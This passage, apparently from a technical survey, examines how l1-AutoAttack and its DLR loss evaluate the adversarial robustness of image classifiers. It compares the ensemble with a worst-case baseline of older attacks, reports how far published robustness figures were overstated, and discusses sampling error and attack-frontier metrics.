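The two forms of l1-APGD share 1,000 iterations, the same total as APGD in the original ensemble, but split them into five untargeted and five targeted runs instead of one and nine. On CIFAR-10, the targeted runs can therefore aim at no more than five of the nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein kept the budgets for FAB and the Square Attack from the other norms, so more than three-quarters of the possible queries go to attacks whose budgets they had not set for l1.

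The *AutoAttack* README (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes a March 2021 announcement of the l1 version and lists no later correction to that version. As of September 2025, the last change to the code was in May 2024. The README can mislead readers who want the l1 settings, because its list of standard budgets is for l2 and l∞, with a single cross-entropy run and nine target classes for APGD. It has no separate entry for l1 and no l1 results, so the 2021 paper remains the source for both.

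### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The second loss addresses the weakness of cross-entropy that let the network by Pang and colleagues resist PGD: very large scores make the gradient round to zero. A classifier converts its scores f_k, often called logits, into probabilities p_k by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

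$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla f_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla f_k,$$

where y is the correct label. Every term has a factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. If p_y is close to 1, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 makes a classifier more confident without changing any predicted label. Consider four classes with scores 5, 3, 1 and −1, the first of them correct. The last column of the table shows the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, defined below.

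| Scores | 1 − p_y | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, −1 | 0.135 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10, −10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, −100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.5 |

l1-APGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and the order of their sizes, so a small gradient is not a problem in itself, but rounding is. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the p_y in the second row rounds to exactly 1. The first term of the gradient disappears, so the gradient still points toward raising the runner-up's score but no longer toward lowering the correct class's score. In the third row, the probabilities of the wrong classes also all round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.

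The margin avoids the exponentials, but it still grows with the scores. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, as ALMA also does. With f₍₁₎ ≥ f₍₂₎ ≥ f₍₃₎ ≥ … for the scores in descending order, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y - \max_{k \neq y} f_k}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}.$$

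The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 for the scores in the first row and −20/40 = −0.5 for those in the second. Multiplying all the scores by a constant factor doesn't change the loss or its gradient with respect to the image, because the factor cancels from the fraction for every image. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change them either. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and positive once it is wrong.

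The denominator contains the third-highest score because, with the second-highest in its place, the numerator and denominator would be equal for every correctly classified image, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. With the third-highest, the attack can increase the loss by bringing the second-highest score level with the correct class's score while the third stays lower.

The targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

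$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator needed another change because t may be the third-ranked class. The old denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would again be stuck at −1. Using the average of the third and fourth scores in the denominator prevents this. In the example, the new denominator is 5 − 0 = 5, so the loss is −0.4 when the second class is the target and −0.8 when the third is.

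A CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues has the same problem as the network by Pang and colleagues. Its clean accuracy is 81.3%. At an l∞ radius of 0.031, its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD on cross-entropy and 41.2% under APGD on the targeted DLR loss. Croce and Hein examined the model's cross-entropy gradient and found that almost every entry was zero.

Across 43 models trained against l∞ changes, average accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the untargeted DLR loss. The DLR loss beat the margin loss by only 1 point on average, but the margin loss failed more seriously at its worst, leaving one model's accuracy 21 points higher than the DLR loss did. The DLR loss was never more than 5 points behind. For l2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

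### What each component contributes

Croce and Hein also ran the four l1 components separately on 16 models, using 1,000 images each. The radius is 12 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 60 for ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with the best single component in bold. "Both APGD" is the pointwise worst case over the two forms of l1-APGD.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Both APGD | AA |
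|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Croce and Hein | **60.8** | **60.8** | 65.9 | 71.8 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Madaan | 54.2 | **52.0** | 54.7 | 62.8 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Maini, "AVG" | 48.9 | **47.5** | 59.5 | 68.4 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Maini, "MSD" | 48.6 | **47.4** | 53.5 | 63.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Augustin | 34.7 | **34.5** | 42.4 | 56.8 | 31.1 | 31.0 |
| Engstrom (l2) | **27.9** | 29.3 | 32.9 | 52.7 | 27.0 | 26.9 |
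| Rice | **25.5** | 26.3 | 30.3 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| Xiao | 32.2 | 33.4 | 78.6 | **20.2** | 27.2 | 16.9 |
| Kim | 17.0 | **16.9** | 22.2 | 36.0 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Carmon | **9.9** | **9.9** | 21.5 | 34.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Xu and Yang | 9.6 | **9.3** | 17.7 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | **6.1** | 6.7 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | |
| Rice (l2) | **13.4** | 13.8 | 16.4 | 23.8 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
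| Rice (l∞) | **3.8** | 4.2 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| Engstrom (l2) | 42.8 | **40.8** | 43.1 | 50.2 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | 5.7 | **5.5** | 18.9 | 23.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The full ensemble gives a lower robust accuracy than its best individual attack on every model. The difference ranges from 0.1 percentage points (one image) on Madaan's model to 3.5 on Augustin's, where robust accuracy falls from 34.5% to 31.0%. On Xiao's k-winners-take-all model, which has masked gradients, it falls from 20.2% to 16.9%.

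Almost all of the gain on Augustin's model comes from combining the two losses. Each form of l1-APGD leaves about 345 images unbroken, but the targeted runs break 36 images that the cross-entropy runs miss and miss 34 that the cross-entropy runs break. FAB and the Square Attack together break one more image.

None of the 16 models shows the scaling problem that motivated the DLR loss. Cross-entropy is never more than 2.2 points behind DLR, and it is ahead on six models. In these l1 results, DLR is useful mainly because it finds different adversarial examples than cross-entropy does. It would still help an evaluator avoid overestimating the robustness of a model like Atzmon's.

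Croce and Hein report results for a single run of l1-APGD, so readers can see how the results change as attacks are added to the ensemble. The next table covers the 12 CIFAR-10 models, with Xiao's in a separate column.

| Attacks | Queries per image, at most | Mean of 11 models (%) | Xiao (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 200 | 32.9 | 41.4 |
| Five runs | 1,000 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
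| With five targeted DLR runs | 2,000 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
| With FAB and Square (AA) | 9,250 | 29.4 | 16.9 |

On the 11 models with usable gradients, four extra cross-entropy runs lower the mean by about 1.7 points, and the five targeted runs lower it by slightly more. The targeted runs add search effort as well as a new loss, so the table does not prove that the new loss caused the drop. But repeated runs of one attack usually bring diminishing returns, so five more cross-entropy runs would probably have lowered the mean by less.

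The last 7,250 queries lower the mean by less than 0.1 points. FAB and the Square Attack together break at most three further images on any of the 15 models other than Xiao's, and on eight of the 15 they break none. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 8, they break at most five further images on any model but Xiao's. On the model that Croce and Hein trained against l1 changes, l1-APGD leaves 603 images unbroken, and the two remaining attacks can use up to 4.4 million queries on these without breaking any.

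On Xiao's model, FAB and the Square Attack break 103 images that both forms of l1-APGD missed. FAB's nine runs break only eight images in all, so the Square Attack accounts for at least 95 of the 103. The gradient attacks are still useful, since together they break 33 images that the Square Attack does not.

FAB has the weakest case for inclusion in the l1 ensemble. It is never the best component on the 16 models, and it can lower the combined figure by at most 0.3 points on 15 of them and 0.8 on Xiao's. FAB does better in l∞, where it was the strongest single component on two CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang, although the full ensemble was about two points stronger. Keeping FAB for l1 is a precaution against models unlike these 16. The Square Attack is also a precaution, but the results for Xiao's model show that it is needed, and an evaluator often can't tell beforehand whether a model's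 gradients are usable.

### Fixed settings

Fixed settings make results comparable across models. Maini and colleagues had reported l1 robust accuracies of 54.0% for their "AVG" model and 53.0% for their "MSD" model at ε = 12, and Madaan and colleagues had reported 55.0% for theirs. Under l1-AutoAttack, the first two models have robust accuracies of 46.8% and 46.5%, while Madaan's has 51.9%, so its lead grows from one or two points to about five.

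They also make errors less likely. The best number of coordinates for SLIDE varies between models, and a poor choice can add more than 40 points to the measured robustness. Someone testing their own defence has little incentive to look for the setting that damages it most. With l1-AutoAttack, the evaluator supplies the model, the images and the radius, and the attacks use the same parameters for everyone.

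A standard run offers no way to spend more computation on a difficult model. Further runs might still find adversarial examples, since l1-APGD lowered robust accuracy from 32.9% to 29.5% over its first ten runs. According to the README, evaluators can use the software with a custom set of attacks and more restarts. Another version, AutoAttack+, uses more computation. It adds untargeted runs of FAB and of APGD on the DLR loss, and gives the untargeted attacks five restarts each, although the README lists no separate l1 settings for it. To keep results comparable, an evaluator can publish the standard figure first and then a second, lower one that includes the extra attacks.

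The same README describes an option that runs every component attack on the full test set and returns the adversarial examples each one finds. This takes more computation than the default, which runs the attacks in sequence, but it provides a result for every attack on every test point.

A more serious objection is that defences can be tuned to a fixed ensemble. Croce and Hein showed how badly a model can overfit to one attack when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 12 on adversarial examples from ten steps of SLIDE. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under 100 iterations of l1-APGD fell to nearly zero, while it remained very robust against SLIDE. Increasing the share of coordinates that SLIDE changes from 1% to 5% prevented the collapse, but the final model's robust accuracy was only about 50%.

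Training with ten steps of l1-APGD avoided the collapse and produced the most l1-robust of the 12 CIFAR-10 models. It is also the clearest test of overfitting to l1-AutoAttack, because l1-APGD finds nearly all of the adversarial examples that the ensemble finds. Attacks from outside the ensemble broke six more of the model's images than the ensemble did, a difference of 0.6 points, and Croce and Hein suspect slight overfitting. The effect is small, but it comes from a single model whose designers were not trying to defeat the ensemble.

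If a defence learned to resist l1-APGD without becoming robust, the ensemble would depend on FAB and the Square Attack. On the 11 CIFAR-10 models with usable gradients, measured robust accuracy is 2.8 to 13.2 points higher under FAB alone than under the full ensemble, and higher still under the Square Attack alone. The two attacks would probably reveal a complete collapse in robustness, like that of the SLIDE-trained model, but they could easily miss an overstatement of several points.

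The original setting has two safeguards. Since September 2021, the software has included automatic checks that flag models for which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. RobustBench also invites submissions of stronger attacks, but this invitation does not cover l1.

### Use in 2026

l1-AutoAttack has not become the universal choice for l1 evaluation. Scionis and colleagues use AutoAttack as their reference for all three norms. In their main experiments, Shirian and colleagues instead run l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN separately. This suits their question, which is how each attack responds to a limit on the change in any one coordinate, and an ensemble would hide the differences.

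*Auto-ART* (2026) presents a framework for automated robustness testing, designed partly to expose weaknesses by testing several norms. Its experiments use ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's l∞ leaderboard. It runs three attacks for l∞, including Auto-PGD, but only EAD for l1, at radii of 1, 3, 5 and 10. On the five l∞-trained CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's comparison, robust accuracy at ε = 12 was 7.6 to 17.9 points higher under EAD with its larger budget than under l1-AutoAttack. The models in *Auto-ART* are therefore probably less robust to l1 attacks than EAD alone can show.

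## The worst case over outside attacks as the reference

To show that l1-AutoAttack (AA) was an advance, Croce and Hein had to compare it with the l1 attacks already in use. The simplest test is to run each of those attacks on the same models and check whether AA leaves a lower robust accuracy than any of them. AA does in almost every case, but so would many mediocre ensembles, because an ensemble tries several attacks on each image and needs only one to succeed.

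Suppose an evaluator has five attacks, each of which independently finds an adversarial example for half of the images that have one. Any two of them combined miss a quarter of these images, while each of the other three misses half. Every pair therefore beats each of the remaining attacks on its own, so this result can't be evidence that the evaluator chose a good pair. If the evaluator also combines the other three, counting a success on an image when any of them succeeds, they miss only an eighth of the images and outperform the pair.

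The second comparison is at least as strict as the first, since an ensemble that matches the combined outside attacks also matches each of them. An ensemble can match each attack without matching the combination.

The attacks in the baseline also have to come from outside the ensemble. If the baseline included all of AA's components, its robust accuracy could never be higher than AA's, so AA could at best tie with it.

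### The baseline of 2021

Croce and Hein call their baseline WC, for "worst case". It combines all the high-budget runs of five attacks: EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, they justify it in the same way, by pointing out that AA is itself an ensemble.

Croce and Hein mostly chose settings that were fair to the rival attacks. They ran B&B with restarts instead of at its weaker default, and they tuned SLIDE for ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 they left SLIDE at its default number of coordinates, although they had found that a smaller number works better on Xiao's k-winners-take-all model. SLIDE is the strongest of the five attacks on that model, so tuning it would probably have lowered the baseline there.

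The baseline is also weak against models that mask gradients, because four of its attacks need gradients and the fifth, the Pointwise Attack, is far weaker than the Square Attack in AA.

### How the comparison changes the result

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on the 12 CIFAR-10 models. "Best rival" is the lowest figure that EAD, ALMA, SLIDE or B&B reaches alone. (The Pointwise Attack alone is never the best.)

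| Model | Best rival, ε = 12 | WC, ε = 12 | AA, ε = 12 | Best rival, ε = 8 | WC, ε = 8 | AA, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 59.9 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Madaan | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Maini, "AVG" | 49.0 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Maini, "MSD" | 47.7 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Augustin | 32.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
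| Engstrom (l2) | 27.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| Rice | 24.2 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 42.9 |
| Xiao | 22.5 | 20.2 | 16.9 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| Kim | 15.7 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 31.8 | 31.4 | 30.1 |
| Carmon | 10.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 25.1 | 22.6 | 21.1 |
| Xu and Yang | 7.8 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 |

At ε = 12, AA beats the best rival on ten of the 12 models and ties with it on Madaan's. Against WC, it wins on only seven and ties on Kim's. Two of its wins over the best rival become losses against WC, because the older attacks together are stronger than AA even though each one alone is weaker. On Rice's model, the best rival leaves 24.2% robust accuracy, AA 24.0% and WC 23.7%. On Xu and Yang's, the three figures are 7.8%, 7.6% and 6.9%.

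The margins are more informative than a count of wins, which gives a one-image difference on Madaan's model the same weight as a 33-image difference on Xiao's. On the 11 models other than Xiao's, AA's average lead is 0.9 points over the best single rival and 0.05 points over WC. At this radius, then, the new ensemble and the combined older attacks are about equally strong on models with usable gradients, which the comparison with single rivals does not show.

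AA does better at ε = 8. It beats WC on nine models, ties on three and loses on none, and its average lead on the same 11 models is 0.8 points. Croce and Hein give no reason for the larger lead, but it shows that the result of a comparison with WC at one radius can't be assumed to hold at another.

The results are mixed on datasets with more classes or larger images. The CIFAR-100 models are from Rice and are tested at ε = 12, and the ImageNet models are from Engstrom and are tested at ε = 60. The ImageNet baseline leaves out the Pointwise Attack because it is too slow on that dataset.

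| Model | Best rival | WC | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, l2-trained | 13.1 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞-trained | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, l2-trained | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet, l∞-trained | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

AA's figure is lower than WC's in two of these comparisons and higher in two, by 0.2 points each. Across all 28 combinations of model and radius, it is lower in 18, equal in four and higher in six, by at most 0.7 points.

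### The model trained with l1-APGD

One of the losses is 0.6 points, on the model that Croce and Hein trained themselves. They attribute it to slight overfitting to l1-APGD, which is plausible because none of the five outside attacks was used in the training.

But AA's largest deficit, 0.7 points, is on Xu and Yang's model, which was trained on l∞ perturbations and not with l1-APGD. AA also trails slightly on Rice's and Madaan's models. A gap of 0.6 points can therefore arise without such overfitting. At ε = 8, the gap on the l1-APGD-trained model disappears, and both sets of attacks leave 70.6% accuracy. However, that model was trained at a radius of 12, and any effect might appear only there. The explanation may be right, but these figures don't establish it.

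### Unequal budgets

Croce and Hein write that AA has less than half of WC's total budget. Counting the forward and backward passes in each attack gives a rough check of this claim. The counts are upper limits per image.

| Attack | Length | Queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 9 × 1,000 iterations | 18,000 |
| B&B | 10 × 100 iterations, plus binary searches | 2,100 |
| SLIDE | 10 × 100 iterations | 2,000 |
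| ALMA | 1,000 iterations | 2,000 |
| **WC without the Pointwise Attack** | | **24,100** |
| **AA** | | **9,250** |

By this count, AA has 38% of the baseline's budget, and including the Pointwise Attack would reduce that share. But EAD often stops early. On three other models, Rony and colleagues measured that EAD used 6,430 queries per CIFAR-10 image with the same nine rounds of 1,000 iterations. With that number, the four attacks would need about 12,500 queries, or 1.4 times AA's maximum.

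EAD also accounts for three-quarters of the baseline's possible queries but is not the strongest rival on any of the 12 models. AA has a similar imbalance, since FAB and the Square Attack use most of its queries and rarely matter. At ε = 12, the ten runs of l1-APGD alone use 2,000 queries, compared with more than 24,000 for WC, but still leave a lower robust accuracy on six models. On five of the other six, they are at most 0.8 points behind WC. On the sixth, Xiao's, they leave 27.2% and WC leaves 20.2%.

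B&B takes the longest to run of the attacks in the baseline. Multiplying the measured low-budget times by ten gives roughly 1,490 seconds for B&B on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,050 for EAD, and 250 each for SLIDE and ALMA. Ten runs of l1-APGD would take about 270 seconds. The extra time for B&B is worthwhile because it is the strongest rival on 11 models.

AA uses fewer queries than WC, so extra computation can't explain the cases where AA finds more adversarial examples. The cases where it finds fewer are harder to interpret, because its attacks may be worse or may have stopped too soon. On Rice's model, AA would need adversarial examples for only three more images to match WC, and a few more restarts of l1-APGD might find them.

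How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To compare how well two sets of attacks use a limited computational budget, the evaluator has to give both the same budget. But to find out whether a reported robust accuracy is too high, the evaluator can use any valid adversarial example, however long it took to find, so a baseline that uses more computation is an advantage.

An evaluator who reports that an ensemble does better than the worst case over other attacks should also list those attacks, their settings and the number of runs. Adding attacks or restarts to WC can lower its robust accuracy but never raise it, so an ensemble that beats a baseline of five attacks might lose to a baseline of ten.

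### Combining both sets

Keeping the baseline separate from the ensemble makes their comparison fair, but combining them gives a better estimate of robust accuracy. An image should then count as robust only if it survives every attack in both sets. Croce and Hein do not report this combined figure, but it can be no higher than the lower of AA and WC, which is 59.7% for their own model, 23.7% for Rice's and 6.9% for Xu and Yang's.

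Robust accuracy against AA and WC combined may well be lower than against either alone. On Kim's model, each leaves 151 of the 1,000 images correctly classified, but these may not be the same images. If each broke ten images that the other missed, the combined robust accuracy would be 14.1% instead of 15.1%.

The baseline can show that AA's figure is wrong, but not that it is correct. Where WC is lower, the difference is a minimum for AA's error on the tested images. AA must have missed at least seven adversarial examples on Xu and Yang's model, six on the one trained with l1-APGD, three on Rice's and one on Madaan's. Where AA is lower or equal, as on the other eight models, the totals don't show whether AA missed any, and it may have missed many. Most of the attacks in both sets follow gradients, so they could easily miss the same images.

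### Published and remeasured accuracy

Five of the 12 CIFAR-10 models came with an l1 figure from the researchers who designed them. Croce and Hein list these next to their own measurements at ε = 12:

| Model | Norms in training | Published | AA | WC | Published minus AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan | l1, l2, l∞ | 55.0 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 3.1 |
| Maini, "AVG" | l1, l2, l∞ | 54.0 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 7.2 |
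| Maini, "MSD" | l1, l2, l∞ | 53.0 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 6.5 |
| Xu and Yang | l∞ | 59.63 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 52.0 |
| Kim (retrained) | l∞ | 81.18 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 66.1 |

Of the five models, Kim's has the highest published robustness to l1 changes and Xu and Yang's has the second highest, but their remeasured figures are the two lowest. Even the weakest of the other three is about three times as robust as either.

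Part of each difference could come from a different radius, different test images or a different version of the model rather than from weak attacks. Some of the original evaluations match the later ones much more closely in these respects than others do.

The match is close for Maini's models. Maini and colleagues used ε = 12 and the first 1,000 test images, ran their attacks with ten restarts, and took the worst case for each image. Their l1 attacks were their own version of PGD, the Pointwise Attack, and a salt-and-pepper attack, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. On the AVG model, accuracy was 54.0% under PGD alone, 77.0% under the Pointwise Attack, and 80.7% under the salt-and-pepper attack. The worst case over all three was also 54.0%. On the MSD model, adding the other two attacks to PGD lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 53.0%, a difference of four images.

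This was already a pointwise worst case over several attacks with restarts, and it still overstated robust accuracy by about seven points. It was the right way to combine the attacks, but only one of them was strong on these models. The weaker attacks were still useful on another model, which Maini and colleagues trained on l1 PGD alone. That model kept 69.1% accuracy under PGD but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack and 7.9% under all three.

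The MSD model's clean accuracy is 81.1% in the original paper and 82.1% in the 2021 evaluation, so the model version or the test images may have changed. This can hardly explain the 6.5-point fall in robust accuracy, because clean accuracy went up.

Maini and colleagues also tested directly how much the attacks matter by evaluating one MNIST model twice at ε = 10. Its l1 robust accuracy was 74.8% against an attack set modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's with no restarts, and 65.0% against the paper's own set with ten restarts.

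The original paper for Madaan's model gives the radius as 2000/255, or about 7.8, but Madaan et al. told Croce and Hein that the published robust accuracy of 55.0% was for ε = 12. The remeasured values support this correction. AA and WC both leave 60.6% at ε = 8, which is slightly larger than 7.8, so reaching 55.0% at 7.8 would have required much stronger attacks than any in either set. Using the stated radius would have made the published figure look like an underestimate of 5.6 points, when it is an overestimate of 3.1.

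The published figure of 59.63% for Xu and Yang's model comes from an early version of the paper. A later revision, *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020), gives results for two l1 attacks at ε = 12 with 50 steps each. The fine-tuned model keeps 59.85% accuracy under ordinary l1 PGD and 27.82% under SLIDE. An adversary can use SLIDE, so by these results the model's robust accuracy is at most 27.82%.

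If the earlier model was about as vulnerable to SLIDE, roughly 32 of the 52 points between the published and remeasured figures come from quoting the result for the weaker attack, and the other 20 come from the further weakness of a 50-step SLIDE run. In the 2021 tests, robust accuracy was 18.2% under SLIDE with 100 steps, 13.9% under SLIDE with ten restarts, and 7.6% under AA. The two models may not be identical, since the revised paper reports a clean accuracy of 82.76% and the 2021 evaluation reports 83.8%.

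The choice of attack also changes which training method looks better. Xu and colleagues tested their model with and without the final fine-tuning. Under ordinary PGD, the version without fine-tuning scores 1.4 points lower (58.47% against 59.85%), but under SLIDE it scores 4.1 points higher (31.92% against 27.82%).

Kim's model shows the largest difference, but this comparison is also the least certain. The model comes from *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), where all training used l∞ changes and l1 attacks were used only to test robustness to "unseen" changes. Its designers could not share the original for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained new models with the published code. They reproduced both the clean accuracy and the l∞ robust accuracy of two variants, but only the l∞ robust accuracy of a third. They used the third because it was the most robust to l1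 attacks.

The 15.1% therefore belongs to a different model from the 81.18%, and the 2021 table gives neither the radius nor the attack behind the published figure. A smaller radius could explain some of the gap. But even at ε = 8 the retrained model's robust accuracy is only 30.1%, and none of the other l∞-trained models in the comparison exceeds 16.9% at ε = 12. The published figure was very likely far too high for ε = 12, though the 66.1-point difference is not a reliable measure of the excess.

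Models whose training included l1 changes lost 3 to 7 points when remeasured, while the two trained only on l∞ changes lost more than 50. The pattern is weak because it rests on five models, but it has a plausible explanation. Researchers who claim l1 robustness as their main result have reason to test it with several attacks, and l1 was only a side result in the other two papers.

### Sampling error and attack error

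Robust accuracy measured on 1,000 images can be wrong in two ways. Sampling error arises because they may be easier or harder than the images the evaluator cares about. Attack error is the share of tested images for which a permitted adversarial example exists but no attack found one.

For a measured value R on n images, the standard error from sampling is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R\,(1-R)}{n}}.$$

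The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points when R is near 60% and n = 1,000, and 0.8 points when R is 7%. On the l1-APGD-trained model, AA and WC differ by six images, or 0.6 points. This is well under one standard error and could be mistaken for noise.

WC and AA attacked the same 1,000 images, so sampling error can't explain the difference between their results on those images. If the images happened to be unusually easy to attack, they were easy for both. WC broke six more of them than AA did, so AA's robust accuracy on these images is at least 0.6 points too high.

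Sampling matters again if the question is whether WC would also be stronger than AA on other images. The answer depends on how often the two disagree. Let b be the number of images that only WC breaks and c the number that only AA breaks, so that b − c = 6. The standard error of the difference between the two robust accuracies is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

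If AA breaks no image that WC misses, then b = 6, c = 0 and the standard error is 0.24 points. The difference of 0.6 points is then about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. With b = 26 and c = 20, the standard error is 0.68 points and the evidence is weak. The difference exceeds two standard errors only if c is 0 or 1. Croce and Hein report the totals but not the overlap, so readers can't tell which case applies. Treating the two evaluations as independent samples would give a standard error of 2.2 points, which is much too large in all of these cases.

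Several of the attacks also start from random points, so a second run of AA or WC might gain or lose a few images. This is another reason not to make much of a gap of one or three images.

Testing more images reduces sampling error but not the error from using a weak attack. If the published 59.63% for Xu and Yang's model comes from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, as its two decimals suggest, its standard error is about 0.5 points. Stronger attacks later brought the figure below 8%, so the overestimate came almost entirely from the weakness of the original attack.

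Sampling error can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, while missed adversarial examples can only make it too high. A symmetric interval such as "59.7% ± 3 points" is therefore misleading for true robust accuracy. For the l1-APGD-trained model, the data support an upper limit of about 62% on similar images, at 95% confidence. They give no lower limit, because nobody knows how many adversarial examples the attacks all missed.

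Sampling error also matters when comparing models. Croce and Hein report that their l1-APGD-trained model is 7.9 points more robust than the runner-up, Madaan's. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this lead, as the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points even without pairing the images. The 0.3-point difference between Maini's two models under AA amounts to three images, which is too few to justify a ranking.

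But a lead can also reflect attacks that miss more adversarial examples on one model than on the other. This is a particular risk when one model was trained on an attack from the ensemble. The 7.9-point lead comes from the WC figures, 59.7% and 51.8%, and would have been 8.4 points under AA. The WC comparison is safer here because none of its five attacks was used to train the winning model.

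## Building an ensemble for a fixed number of queries

In 2021, Croce and Hein compared AA with a baseline of five fixed attacks, one radius at a time. Later researchers used the worst case over a much larger pool of attacks as a target. They measure how close an attack comes to this target across all radii, then look for a small ensemble that comes as close as possible with a given number of queries.

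### The attack frontier

Let d_a(i) be the l1 norm of the smallest successful change that attack a finds for image i. It is 0 if the model mislabels the image without any change, and infinite if the attack finds nothing. The robustness curve of the model under attack a is

$$\rho_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, d_a(i) > \varepsilon \,\big],$$

and a stronger attack has a lower curve.

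In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues used such curves to compare 576 attacks for l0, l2 and l∞, which they built by recombining components of known attacks. No attack was best at every budget. As a reference, they defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget takes the lowest model accuracy that any of the attacks achieves. They scored each attack by the area between its curve and the ensemble's.

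The envelope still uses one attack for all images at any given radius. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, take the minimum for each image instead:

$$d^*(i) = \min_{a} d_a(i).$$

These distances form the pool's attack frontier. Their curve is the pointwise worst case at every radius, so no attack in the pool can have a curve below it.

To turn the gap into a number, let ε_min be the radius at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. This is the largest of the distances d*(i), so the image that is hardest to attack determines it. The area under the robustness curve up to that point is

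$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{d_a(i),\ \varepsilon_{\min}\}.$$

The second form is easier to picture. It is the average distance the attack needs, with every distance above ε_min counted as ε_min. With C for the clean accuracy, the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is

$$\mathrm{AOI}_a = \frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_a}{C\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_*},$$

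where the star stands for the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε_min scores 0. Researchers usually give the score in per cent and average it over models.

Take two attacks on three images that the model labels correctly:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6.00 | 0.80 |
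| Attack B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 5.67 | 0.87 |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5.00 | 1 |

Here ε_min is 10, so B's distance of 12 counts as 10. Attack A reduces the distance by an average of 10 − 6 = 4 units out of a possible 10 − 5 = 5, which gives 0.80. At a radius of 3.5, each attack breaks one of the three images, so the lower envelope is two-thirds. The frontier is one-third because the attacks break different images.

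The AOI depends heavily on the hardest image. If the distances for image 3 were 100 and 120 instead of 10 and 12, ε_min would be 100 and the two scores would rise to 0.985 and 0.990. But A would be just as weak on image 2 as before, and at ε = 5 it would still fail on two images where the frontier fails on one. An attack can therefore have an AOI of 98% or 99% and still have a large error at the radius an evaluator cares about.

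### What the first rankings showed for l1

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. They wrapped each model in code that counts forward and backward passes, stops the attack at the limit and returns the best result so far. Fixed-radius attacks such as APGD had to search within the same limit for the smallest radius at which they succeeded.

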